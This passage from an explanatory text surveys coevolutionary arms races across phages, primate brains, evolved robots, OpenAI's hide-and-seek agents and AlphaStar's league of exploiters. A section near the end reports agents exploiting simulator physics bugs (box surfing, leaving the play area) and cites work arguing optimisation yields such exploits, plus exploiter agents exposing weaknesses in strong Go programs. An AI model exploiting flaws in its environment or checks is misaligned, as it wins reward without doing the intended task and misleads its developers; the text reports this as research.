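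Population training relies on varied opponents to break cycles, but results conflict on whether variety does the same in nature. Bacteria that evolved alongside a diverse set of phages shifted from fluctuating selection towards an arms race, but *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution* found the opposite with two variants of a single phage.

### Bacteria and phages on horse chestnut leaves

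Arms races are more common in laboratory flasks than in natural habitats. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015) suggests that this may be because flasks are simpler. When researchers added competing species of bacteria to cultures of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its phage, coevolution between the bacterium and the phage shifted towards fluctuating selection.

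Their main natural example is the bacteria and phages inside the leaves of horse chestnut trees. Phages from the end of the season were best at infecting bacteria from a month or two earlier, and worse at infecting those from four months earlier. They had lost some of their ability to infect their former hosts, as expected under fluctuating selection.

However, the bacteria on the same trees behaved differently. Koskella and Parr (2015), in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, collected leaves monthly from eight trees in an Oxfordshire park from June to September. They tested September bacteria against phages from all four months. The bacteria resisted the phages of June, July and August better than those of September, with no sign of losing their older defences. This pattern held even for phages from other trees, and by itself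 it looks like an arms race.

Meanwhile, the balance between bacteria and phages barely changed. About 90 percent of July bacteria resisted July phages from their own tree, and 89 percent of September bacteria resisted September phages from theirs.

Koskella and Parr suggest that the difference between the two sides comes from how attack and defence work. A bacterium that alters or loses one attachment site shuts out every phage that depends on it. A phage has to fit a particular site, and fitting a new one may mean no longer fitting the old one. So one side may keep its old defences while the other loses its old attacks, and a time-shift test on only one side would show only one of these patterns.

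There are other explanations. Phages reproduce faster than bacteria, so they go through more generations in the same four months. Over several seasons, the bacteria might show losses too. The mix of phage species may also have changed during the summer. In that case, the September bacteria may have resisted the June phages because those phages had never specialised in bacteria like them.

### Models in which social rivals favour intelligence

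Phages and bacteria show that arms races happen, but not that rivalry among companions makes animals cleverer. Gavrilets and Vose (2006), in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, tested whether Humphrey's ratchet could work in principle. In their simulation, males in a population of 50 to 150 compete for mates using strategies they invent or learn from others. Genes control how easily a male learns and how many strategies his brain can hold. An increase in either trait lowers his chance of surviving to adulthood. Each strategy has a fixed value in contests, and more valuable strategies tend to be harder to learn. A male's strength is the total value of the strategies he knows, and his chance of winning depends on how much stronger he is than his rival. In the standard runs, a male who wins every contest fertilises ten females.

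The simulations go through three phases. In the dormant phase, brains stay close to zero for thousands of generations, because learning ability and storage capacity are useless without each other. A male who can learn but cannot store what he learns has the disadvantages of the trait and none of the benefits. Eventually both traits last in the population long enough for males to start learning from one another. A "cognitive explosion" follows, in which every increase in either trait brings more strategies and more matings. In the saturation phase, the disadvantages of a large brain stop further growth, although storage capacity also ends up close to the maximum the program allows.

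Gavrilets and Vose conclude that significant cognitive abilities could evolve this way in 10,000 to 20,000 generations. At 20 to 25 years a generation, that is 200,000 to 500,000 years. The strategies in circulation become simpler during the explosion because, although complex strategies help the males who know them, simple ones spread faster from one brain to another.

The model assumes that social skill can be ranked on a single scale. Only the difference in total strength affects a contest, as in Elo ratings, and no strategy counters any other, so a male who learns one more strategy can only become stronger. The simulation therefore shows that competition can enlarge brains if social skill works this way, but it doesn't test whether it does. Gavrilets and Vose present it as a check on the logic of the hypothesis, not as proof of what happened to human ancestors.

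In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) evolved small neural networks against one another, using repeated rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, both players share the benefit of any cooperation. Each would like the other to do the work, but would rather do it alone than have nobody do it. Each network received both players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating. Mutations could give it up to ten neurons for calculation and ten for memory, but every neuron reduced its fitness. In each generation, 50 networks all played one another. The researchers ran ten simulations of 50,000 generations for each game.

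Many networks came to resemble tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Some cooperated at first and then began to defect, while others remembered several rounds and punished only repeated defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, larger networks had the greatest advantage when cooperation was rising from a low level, because they could favour partners who cooperated in return. Once cooperation was common, networks that cooperated unconditionally could also spread. Defectors then exploited them, and cooperation collapsed.

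The strategies therefore cycled, repeatedly bringing back the conditions that favoured larger networks. In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks was stronger when more of the population played conditional strategies such as tit-for-tat, though the correlations were modest (about 0.2). In the prisoner's dilemma, this relationship appeared only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. McNally and colleagues describe the process as a Machiavellian arms race. If they are right, escalation and cycling can occur together, with old strategies returning while selection favours larger brains. But they measured the strength of selection, and because their simulation limited networks to 20 neurons, it could not show whether growth would continue.

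Cooperation may also encourage deception. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, analysed a population with three kinds of individual. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help them. Honest defectors never help, and everyone can see it. Deceivers never help either, but pay a cost $d$ to hide the fact. Helping costs the helper $c$ and gives the partner $b$. Cooperators help an honest defector by mistake with probability $s$, and a deceiver fools them with probability $q$, so a deceiver receives help with probability $q + s - qs$. A few deceivers can spread among cooperators if

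$$b(q + s - qs) - d > b - c.$$

When $b = 1.5$, $c = 0.5$ and $s = 0.2$, a deceiver whose deception works 80 percent of the time receives help in 84 percent of encounters. It can spread as long as hiding lowers its payoff by less than 0.26. If deception works only half the time, a deceiver cannot spread even if hiding doesn't lower its payoff at all.

Once deceivers have replaced the cooperators, though, nobody is left to fool, and honest defectors do better because they put no effort into hiding. Deception persists only if it becomes less effective as it becomes more common, for example because cooperators learn to spot it. If $q$ falls steadily as the share of deceivers rises and $d$ is 0.2, the equations settle at about 68 percent cooperators and 32 percent deceivers. In this model, animals that never cooperated conditionally would gain nothing from this kind of deceit, since there would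 be no trust to exploit.

### A model in which they do not

Gavrilets and Vose treated the burden of a brain as a penalty on survival, and McNally and colleagues subtracted it from fitness. In both models, fiercer competition does not make a brain harder to sustain. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, dropped this assumption by tracking the energy that an individual obtains and uses. Their model covers females, who divide their energy between the brain, reproduction and the rest of the body. The brain learns and stores skills, which bring in more energy. The amount of energy that goes to each use at each age evolves.

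In González-Forero and Gardner's model, an individual obtains energy by meeting four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against a rival, or with a partner against two rivals. They tried combinations of the four to find which produced adults with the brain and body sizes of modern humans. The best match was 60 percent ecological challenges, 30 percent cooperation, 10 percent competition between groups, and almost no competition between individuals.

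These percentages are shares of the challenges an individual faces. They don't measure how much each type of challenge contributes to a large brain. In the model of human evolution, only ecological challenges make brains bigger. Cooperation makes them smaller because an individual can rely on a partner's skills instead of using resources to acquire her own. Competition between groups has a similar effect because it also involves working with a partner.

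Competition between individuals can enlarge brains in the model, but it produces animals with larger brains and smaller bodies than humans. Frequent competition can also make brain growth collapse. When rivals have large brains, energy becomes so hard to obtain that a still larger brain would not yield enough extra energy to sustain it, and individuals do better to stop growing and reproduce early. As with the phages, escalation ends because it becomes an increasing burden. In some runs, brain size rises and falls in cycles instead of settling.

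In *The human brain from ecology and seemingly culture*, a short account of the work, González-Forero recalls that he had been a doctoral student of Gavrilets and took up brain evolution because he found the social hypotheses appealing. An earlier version of the model left out social interactions only to keep it manageable, and he was surprised that it still produced very large brains.

The result depends on what the individuals compete for. In the energy model, they compete for the same energy they need to build a brain, so competition leaves them less energy for building one. In Gavrilets and Vose's model, males compete for mates, and losing does not leave them hungry. Real primates compete for both energy and mates. The energy model also gives each individual a single level of skill, so it has no more room for counter-strategies than the mating model.

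Human-sized brains appear in the model only if young individuals keep gaining substantially more energy as they become more skilled. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have made this possible, since a child who can learn from the whole group takes longer to run out of useful things to learn. Ecological problems drive brain growth in the model, but social life may still matter if the young need others' knowledge to make a large brain worthwhile.

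### Comparing species

The models give conflicting results about what could have happened, and comparisons between living species have not established what actually happened. Byrne and Corp reported in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004) that observers had recorded more tactical deception in species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. Tactical deception means using normal behaviour in a way that another animal is likely to misread, to the deceiver's advantage.

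McNally and Jackson returned to this question with data on 24 primate species. They scored each species from 0 to 3 according to whether its members form coalitions, share food and help care for others' young. More cooperative species deceived more, as their model predicts. Once they controlled for cooperativeness and for how much each species had been studied, neocortex size made no significant difference. That does not rule out an effect, because 24 species are too few to separate related factors reliably. McNally and Jackson also acknowledge that the records of deception are almost all anecdotes, and an observer who expects cunning from a chimpanzee may be more likely to report it.

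Diet has been the main rival to social life as an explanation for large primate brains. DeCasien, Williams and Higham argued in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017) that fruit-eating predicts a large brain better than group size does. Fruit is rich in energy, and finding it takes a good memory for places. Humphrey may have underestimated how hard it is to find food because the gorillas he studied were surrounded by edible leaves.

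Robin Dunbar, who made group size the standard test of what he called the social brain hypothesis, replied to such findings with Susanne Shultz in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017). They argued that many of the rival explanations address different questions, because an animal needs both a reason to evolve a larger brain and a way to feed it. A link with diet may show how primates fed their larger brains, while the reason they needed them was still social. The distinction is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a correlation with diet no longer counts against it.

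The most recent studies also disagree. Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, compared two wild populations of a small Lake Tanganyika cichlid that lives in empty snail shells. In one population, the shells lie close together, and a fish has about six neighbours within half a metre. In the other, the shells are far apart, and a fish usually has only its mate nearby. Fish in the crowded population interacted about seven times as often. At the same body weight, their brains were about 17 percent larger, and the telencephalon, a region involved in social decisions, was larger relative to the rest of the brain. The two populations fed at about the same rate, so food is not an obvious explanation.

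Comparing populations of one species avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between species. But there were only two populations, 14 kilometres apart, and any other difference between the two places could explain the difference in brain size. Fish brains also change readily with experience, so the crowded fish may have grown larger brains because they had busier lives, without any evolution.

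Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) examined octopuses, squid and cuttlefish in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*. These animals have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates for their size, but many live alone, die after breeding once and sometimes eat one another. Across 79 species, those that live in shallow water or on the seafloor had larger brains, while measures of sociality showed no such relationship. Basava and colleagues had registered their predictions in advance. They suggest that a complex habitat with plenty of food makes learning useful and supplies the energy a large brain needs.

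Octopuses show that a lineage can evolve a large brain without much social life, so a large brain is not in itself a sign of a competitive social past, although this doesn't refute a theory about primates. Basava and colleagues also survey other kinds of animals, and the results vary widely. Birds in groups of 5 to 30 tend to have larger brains than solitary birds or birds in big flocks. In carnivores, an apparent link between brain size and social life seems to come only from the dog family. Among reptiles other than birds, solitary species have the larger brains. Yet a recent meta-analysis they cite found an overall positive relationship between sociality and cognition, both within and between species, though nearly all its studies concern primates, other mammals and birds.

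### What brain size cannot show about strategy

A correlation between group size and brain size does not show which came first. Large groups may favour large brains, or large brains may make large groups possible. González-Forero and Gardner give this as one reason for building a causal model.

Even if social life did enlarge primate brains, the correlation would not show what the extra tissue was for. It could help primates outwit rivals, but also recognise companions, keep track of favours or learn where others find food. McNally and Jackson's analysis suggests that these uses are hard to separate, since the species that cooperate most also seem to deceive most.

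Deception doesn't necessarily require much brainpower, either. *Catch me if you can*, a study of wild black-striped mice, reports that they dodge with a flexibility that suggests intentional deception. It uses the psychologist Robert Mitchell's four-level scale of deception. At the first level, an animal or plant deceives by its appearance, like a daisy whose spots resemble female flies. At the second, it deceives through a fixed response, such as freezing. At the third, an animal has learned that a certain act gets it what it wants, but doesn't intend to mislead anyone. At the fourth, it intends to deceive. The third level is enough to explain the behavior of Byrne's screaming young monkey, and a count of deceptive acts would not distinguish that level from the fourth.

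Biologists also cannot tell escalation from cycling from brain size alone. In McNally and colleagues' simulation, cooperation rose and collapsed repeatedly while selection continued to favour larger networks, so the size of the networks would not reveal those reversals. Fossil skulls have the same limitation. They preserve the approximate volume of an early human's brain, but we cannot test whether that human's bluffs would still work on us.

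## Simulation experiments: predator and prey robots, and hide-and-seek

Researchers who simulate an arms race can save every generation and replay any match, which is impossible for contests between early humans. They also know exactly what each competitor can sense and what it gains by winning. But the simulated world is far simpler than the one any animal lives in.

### Robots that chase and flee

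In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) evolved two kinds of small wheeled robot against each other in a square arena 47 centimetres across. The predator had a camera with a narrow view, and the prey carried a black marker that stood out against the white walls. The prey had only infrared sensors with a range of three or four centimetres, but it could drive twice as fast as the predator.

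A very small neural network turned each robot's sensor readings directly into wheel speeds. The robot's genes, a string of 0s and 1s, fixed the strength of every connection, so the robot learned nothing during its lifetime. In every generation, each of 100 predators and 100 prey played ten matches against the best opponents of the ten previous generations. A match ended when the predator touched the prey or after about 50 seconds. The winner scored 1 and the loser 0. The 20 best robots of each kind each had five offspring, with random mutations.

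Nolfi and Floreano ran the experiment ten times in simulation, for 100 generations each time. They also repeated it with real robots, which performed about as well, although the extra noise eliminated some fragile strategies.

To look for progress, they used a test they called the Master Tournament, which is similar to the biologists' time-shift test. The best robot of each generation plays the best opponent of every generation, past and future. In an arms race, later robots should do better in this tournament, but on average over the ten runs they did not. Within a single run, performance sometimes rose for a while and then suddenly dropped.

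Floreano and Nolfi (1997), in *Adaptive Behavior in Competing Co-Evolving Species*, had already seen this in a similar experiment. Predators from around generation 90 did fairly well against the prey of their own time but could hardly catch the best prey of the first ten generations. They no longer chased prey, but backed slowly against a wall and waited for fast-moving prey to come to them.

The robots cycled through four strategies. Predators either chased the prey or stayed roughly where they were and struck when it came close. Prey either kept still near a wall or raced around the arena. Chasing works against prey that keeps still, because the prey's sensors do not cover every direction. Racing works against a chaser, because the prey is faster, but racing prey tends to run into a predator that waits. Keeping still works against a predator that waits, but makes chasing worthwhile again.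 In the best run of the 1998 experiment, the prey began racing at generation 21, stopped after 15 generations, and resumed at generations 58 and 98.

Keeping old opponents helped, as expected from the mathematics. When Nolfi and Floreano drew each robot's ten opponents at random from all previous generations, a method called the Hall of Fame, average performance in the Master Tournament rose steadily and ended close to the maximum. In direct matches, though, the Hall of Fame robots were only somewhat better than the others.

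Giving the prey a camera also helped. Prey that saw the predator coming could refine their escapes instead of switching strategies, and both sides then improved without the Hall of Fame. With the camera, robots evolved by the ordinary procedure tended to beat Hall of Fame robots, although results varied a lot between runs. Nolfi and Floreano point out that as the Hall of Fame grows, a robot plays an increasing share of its matches against opponents that have stopped evolving.

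They also asked whether coevolution can find solutions that ordinary evolution cannot. In a harder arena with 13 obstacles, they took the best prey from each of ten coevolutionary runs and evolved new predators against each one separately, keeping the prey fixed. In eight of the ten attempts, the best new predators caught the prey less than 15 percent of the time. By contrast, in nine of the ten coevolutionary runs, the best predators caught the best prey at least 25 percent of the time. Early predators almost never caught the fixed prey, so selection had almost no differences in success to act on.

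But specialists could still beat the coevolved champions. Evolution from scratch readily produced prey that could escape a particular champion predator and, in the simpler arenas, predators that could catch a particular champion prey. These specialists are an early example of what researchers now call exploiters, agents trained only to find and use the weaknesses of a particular opponent or population.

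Nolfi and Floreano concluded that cycling isn't always a failure, because when no strategy beats every opponent, a population does best by switching quickly to whichever one currently works. They suggested that this would favour individuals that can change their behaviour within a lifetime. The 1997 experiment, which included robots whose connections could vary as they moved, offers some support. Predators pursued better when their connections changed with experience, and prey used random noise in their connections to flee unpredictably.

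### An arms race that lasted 100,000 generations

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, kept predators and prey improving for much longer. Predators and prey took turns evolving, and the method was meant to filter out what they call opportunistic changes, which help a robot against its present opponents but make it worse against others.

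1. Sort the 80 prey into ten groups according to which predators do well against them, and choose the best prey from each group.
2. Choose the predator that does best against each of those ten prey.
3. Evolve the ten predators against the ten prey for 100 generations.
4. Test the evolved predators and the original 80 against all 80 prey, giving more weight to success against strong prey, and keep the best 80 predators.

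The two sides swap roles every 500 generations. The last step is the important one because the evolving predators have not recently practised against 70 of the 80 prey. Machine-learning researchers similarly test a model on data kept out of its training.

Simione and Nolfi ran this experiment five times, for 150,000 generations each. Predators scored higher the faster they caught the prey. Predators from the end of the experiment scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 but only about 0.25 against prey of their own time. The robots also improved against opponents they had never met. Predators kept getting measurably better against the prey of the final generation until about generation 80,000, and prey kept getting measurably better against the final predators until about generation 120,000. The robots' movements also became more complex, with more frequent changes of speed and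 direction.

As a control, Simione and Nolfi ran a plain version in which every robot always played all 80 current opponents. The robots made no lasting progress, so playing many opponents was not enough to sustain it. Adding an obstacle also made little difference to whether progress continued, whereas Nolfi and Floreano had found that more varied arenas sometimes delayed cycling.

Selection in animals acts on the encounters they actually have, without a separate test before they reproduce. A change that helps against current rivals will therefore spread even if it would have failed against others. Local populations that evolve apart and then mix might go through something like the fourth step, but the experiment did not test this.

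### Signals among robots that compete for food

Unlike predators and prey, members of a group often have something to gain from each other. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated groups of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only at close range. A robot gained a point for every moment beside the food and lost one for every moment beside the poison. Robots could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no penalty, but only eight robots could fit around the food, so attracting others to it was a disadvantage.

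The signals that evolved depended on whether the robots in a group were identical or unrelated, and on whether selection acted on groups or individuals. When the robots in each group were identical and the most successful groups reproduced, useful signals appeared in all 20 runs. Robots lit up near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other eight. When the robots in each group were unrelated and the most successful individuals reproduced, robots tended to light up far from the food. Even so, robots in 17 of the 20 runs were attracted to blue light. These groups did worse than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled.

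The signal's origin helps explain this response to a misleading signal. At first the robots flashed at random. As they became better at finding food, more of them gathered there, so more blue light came from the food and following the light helped robots find it. Once robots followed the light, a robot could keep rivals away from the food by flashing somewhere else. The deception depended on a habit that had evolved because it was useful, much as deceivers in McNally and Jackson's model depend on conditional cooperators.

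Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed this process more closely in groups of unrelated robots. They divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them by the amount of blue light in each, and recorded the share of time $p_q$ that the food lay in the quarter ranked $q$. The information in the light is then

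$$I = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 4}, \qquad H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q .$$

It is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if the food's direction can always be determined from the ranking. It peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. If the other three quarters were equally likely, the food would have been in the brightest quarter about 52 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

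The robots then evolved to emit less light near the food, and the information in the light fell quickly but never reached zero in 500 generations. Mitri and colleagues explain that as the light becomes less informative, other robots respond to it less, so a robot loses less by lighting up near the food. Selection for concealment therefore weakens, which also allows the robots' behavior to vary. In the last ten generations, about 61 percent of robots never lit up near the food, while 11 percent did so more than half the time.

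The 2007 paper describes the robots' emitting less light near the food than elsewhere as deception, while the 2009 paper describes much the same behaviour as suppression of information. Selection can produce misleading signals even in agents that have no concept of a signal. The robots in the 2007 experiment had only 30 connections between sensors and outputs, and none of them learned during its lifetime. On Mitchell's scale of deception, their behaviour is at most the second level, a fixed response.

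### The rules of hide-and-seek

The best-known experiment of this kind with learning agents is a game of hide-and-seek, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), a study mainly by researchers at OpenAI. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated arena with randomly placed walls and rooms. It also contained two ramps and three to nine boxes, some long enough to serve as walls. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

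Each game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and no agent received a reward during that phase. At each later step, every hider received 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents received a penalty for straying too far from the play area, but no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

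A single policy controlled all the agents on both teams. Each agent acted on its own observations, which included the objects and agents in view and the team it was on. Training a separate policy for each agent produced the same strategies but took more games.

The policy learned by proximal policy optimisation, a common form of reinforcement learning. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect. If an action turns out better than expected, training makes it more likely. To keep any one update from changing the policy too much, the method maximises

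$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\ell_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\ell_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is how much better than expected the action at step $t$ turned out, and $\ell_t$ is its new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, as in this experiment, there is no further gain from making a good action more than 20 percent likelier in one update.

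During training, the critic had information about the whole arena, including the parts that walls hid from the agents. When the critic was limited to what the agents could see, the agents never learned the hiders' defence against ramps, even with the same amount of computing.

### Six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy

The agents went through six stages.

| Stage | Who adapts | New strategy | Games played so far |
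|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Both | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | From the start |
| 2. Forts | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| 3. Ramps | Seekers | Push a ramp to the shelter and climb in | About 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders | Lock the ramps far from the shelter before building it | About 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers | Climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
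| 6. Surf defence | Hiders | Lock all the boxes and ramps before hiding | Later still |

The series is a clear example of an autocurriculum, because each strategy changes what is worth learning next. A ramp is useless to a seeker while the hiders are in the open, but once they are behind walls, the seeker needs it to get in. Hiders gain nothing from moving ramps out of the way until seekers have started using them.

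Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, since it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. But agents in the simulator can push themselves along even when they aren't touching the floor, so an agent standing on a box and holding it can move the box too. Seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride it to the shelter.

To stop seekers from surfing on boxes, hiders had to lock everything before the seekers were released, and small teams often didn't have enough time. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. Teammates shared their reward and learned to divide the work, often by each bringing a different box to the building site.

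The sequence looks like escalation because the final defence includes the earlier ones. A hider that locks everything and then builds a fort should be safe from seekers that know only how to chase or use ramps. However, Baker and colleagues report no tournament between early and late policies, so, unlike Nolfi and Floreano, they did not test this directly. Late seekers might have forgotten how to deal with hiders that simply run.

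### What the sequence depended on

The agents needed a great deal of training to reach the later stages. In one test with the standard settings, they needed 132.3 million games, somewhat more than the figure in the table, and 34 hours on a large computing system to reach ramp defence. Each adjustment of the network used a standard batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. Halving the batch size made little difference to the number of games needed, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 the agents never reached ramp defence.

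Variety in the arena also mattered. One-against-one games with a fixed set of seven boxes still produced all six stages if the walls and starting positions varied. Without walls, teams of one to three went through four stages, while single agents went through only two. In most of those one-against-one games, the hiders ran away with a box as a moving shield, which is a simpler solution to the same problem. The rules and the reward were the same throughout, so they don't by themselves determine how long an arms race lasts. The surroundings must make new solutions possible and probably also keep agents from settling for an easy one.

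The agents used the boxes differently in other games. In one, seekers earned points by collecting food pellets and hiders tried to stop them. The hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in, rather than building a large fort around the food as Baker and colleagues had expected.

### Rivals compared with curiosity

A lone agent can also find things to learn if researchers reward it for novelty. In the simplest version that Baker and colleagues tried, an agent that had been in a situation $N$ times received a reward of $0.1/\sqrt{N}$ for being in it again, so less familiar situations earned larger rewards. When situations were defined only by the boxes' positions, the agent moved around and pushed boxes a great deal. It moved the boxes much less when the definition also included their rotation and speed, or everything the hide-and-seek agents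 could observe.

There are always new combinations of angles and speeds, most of them of no interest. To get useful behaviour, researchers would have to decide in advance which features matter, while in hide-and-seek the opponents make some features matter. A more advanced curiosity method, which rewards an agent when a network fails to predict the output of another network with random weights, did slightly better than counting how often each full situation occurs. The comparison is rough because it measures how far boxes move, and an agent can push a box a long way without building anything.

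Baker and colleagues then tested whether what the agents had learned in hide-and-seek helped them with other tasks. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks and compared them with agents first trained using curiosity and agents trained from scratch.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result of training on hide-and-seek first |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes go behind walls and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity |
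| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final result as starting from scratch, but slower |

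The last result is surprising, since hiders spend much of the game building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills are tied to the situations in which they learned them. On this account, features such as a memory for places carry over more easily than skills.

Their tests of agents from different stages fit this explanation. On lock and return, agents from the last stage did 20 percent better than agents from the first. On the two building tasks, agents that had not yet learned to use any tools did about as well as those that had. Agents in the first stage were very good at counting hidden boxes, but this ability then disappeared, so a long arms race can also destroy a skill that the current contest doesn't reward.

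### Loopholes and other minds

Baker and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and expect that agents in this version of the game would not get past the six stages. They found that the agents were very good at exploiting flaws in the simulation. Some hiders, for example, left the play area, shielding themselves with boxes. Box surfing also depends on a flaw, so the last two stages arose only because the simulated physics was wrong. Without that flaw, ramp defence might well have been the last stage, as the researchers first thought.

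Box surfing is still an adaptation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, and argues that the same optimisation process produces both discoveries and exploits. An agent can't tell a clever use of the rules from a mistake in them, because both earn reward. Animals also exploit whatever works, but natural physics has no programming errors.

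Agents in the simulated hide-and-seek game don't need to think about where the seeker believes they are, as a child playing the game might, because the reward depends on lines of sight. A hider can learn to lock up ramps because hiders that do so get caught less often. Byrne thinks this kind of learning explains most apparent plotting in monkeys, though the simulation involves many millions of trials. The network may still have learned something about what opponents can see, since that would be useful, but the five tests could not show this because the agent is alone in all of them.

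In the standard version of the game, every teammate and rival runs on the same policy. The interactive history therefore lacks encounters with strangers who learned the game differently, and nothing tests how the agents would cope with one.

### Hide-and-seek with pretrained models

Recent work has used hide-and-seek for other purposes. *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026) presents a fast simulator for training teams of up to 20 searchers, intended for uses such as search and rescue. It does not repeat the experiment on tools.

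*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from MirroS, is closer to the original. It replaces the untrained networks with a pretrained model that receives generated images of the arena and acts by writing short programs. One hider prepares the arena, and then one seeker takes its turn. After each round of five games, each side reviews what it did and saw, and adds written advice to a "playbook" that it can consult in later rounds. In the recorded run, hiders built a shelter from panels by the fourth round (within about 20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by the tenth (within about 50).

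The 2019 agents needed about 25 million and 100 million games, but *AgentGarten* warns against treating this as a measure of efficiency. Its agents already knew from pretraining what ramps and walls are for, and they may have read about the earlier experiment, which is widely known. They still had to learn how to carry out the idea. In one game, a seeker jumped from the ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

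So text can supply many of the strategies that self-play otherwise has to discover, but players still need practice to make them work. It is less clear whether improvement on one side led the other to improve. *AgentGarten* lists ramp use as the last milestone and does not describe a hider that learned to put the ramps out of reach.

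## Training a league of rivals, and what exploiters still find

The agents in hide-and-seek never faced an opponent that had learned the game separately. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league of different agents, some of which were trained only to beat the others. It then played people online and outranked 99.8 percent of them, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), though those people had little chance to study it. Researchers who trained agents to attack other top self-play programs, including a Go program far stronger than any human, found weaknesses that the programs' own training had not exposed.

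### Starting from human games

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and armies, and scout an opponent whose units they mostly can't see. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from about $10^{26}$ options. Many strategies beat one another in cycles, so plain self-play is risky.

A learner can also get stuck. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will do worse at first, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to show that aircraft are worthwhile.

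Vinyals and colleagues therefore began with imitation. They trained a network for each of the game's three races, or sides, to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games between players in the top 22 percent. They then refined these networks on 16,000 wins by very strong players. Imitation alone produced agents that could build every unit in the game and outranked 84 percent of human players.

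The human games continued to shape the agents during reinforcement learning. Training penalized an agent when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network. Main agents also sometimes received extra reward for following the opening and unit choices of a randomly selected human game.

### Three roles in the league

Twelve agents trained at the same time. Each regularly added a frozen copy of itself to the league, where it stayed as a possible opponent. After 44 days the league had almost 900 players.

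| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | One another and all frozen players | Main agents, current and past | All frozen players |
| When they add a frozen copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
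| Return to the imitating network | Never | After every copy | After one copy in four, on average |

The main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to keep. They played 35 percent of their games against current main agents and 50 percent against frozen players from the whole league. The remaining 15 percent were against past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat.

A main exploiter only needs to find a strategy that the current main agents handle badly, even if that strategy is useless against all other players. Once it has succeeded or run out of time, it starts again from the imitating network, so it can find a different weakness instead of refining its last strategy. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat.

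Fictitious play would give all past players an equal share of the games, but this wastes time on opponents the agent almost always beats. It also gives the agent little reason to learn to beat a rare counter-strategy. In a league of 900, an agent would meet a given exploiter in only one game in 900, so it could lose all of those games with hardly any effect on its average. AlphaStar's agents instead met a frozen opponent with a probability proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and $p$ sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used $x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of about their own strength.

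For example, with three opponents and $p = 2$, the shares would be:

| Agent's chance of winning | Equal shares | Hard opponents favoured | Even matches favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 50% | 33% | 24% | 65% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 23% |

### What each part of the league contributed

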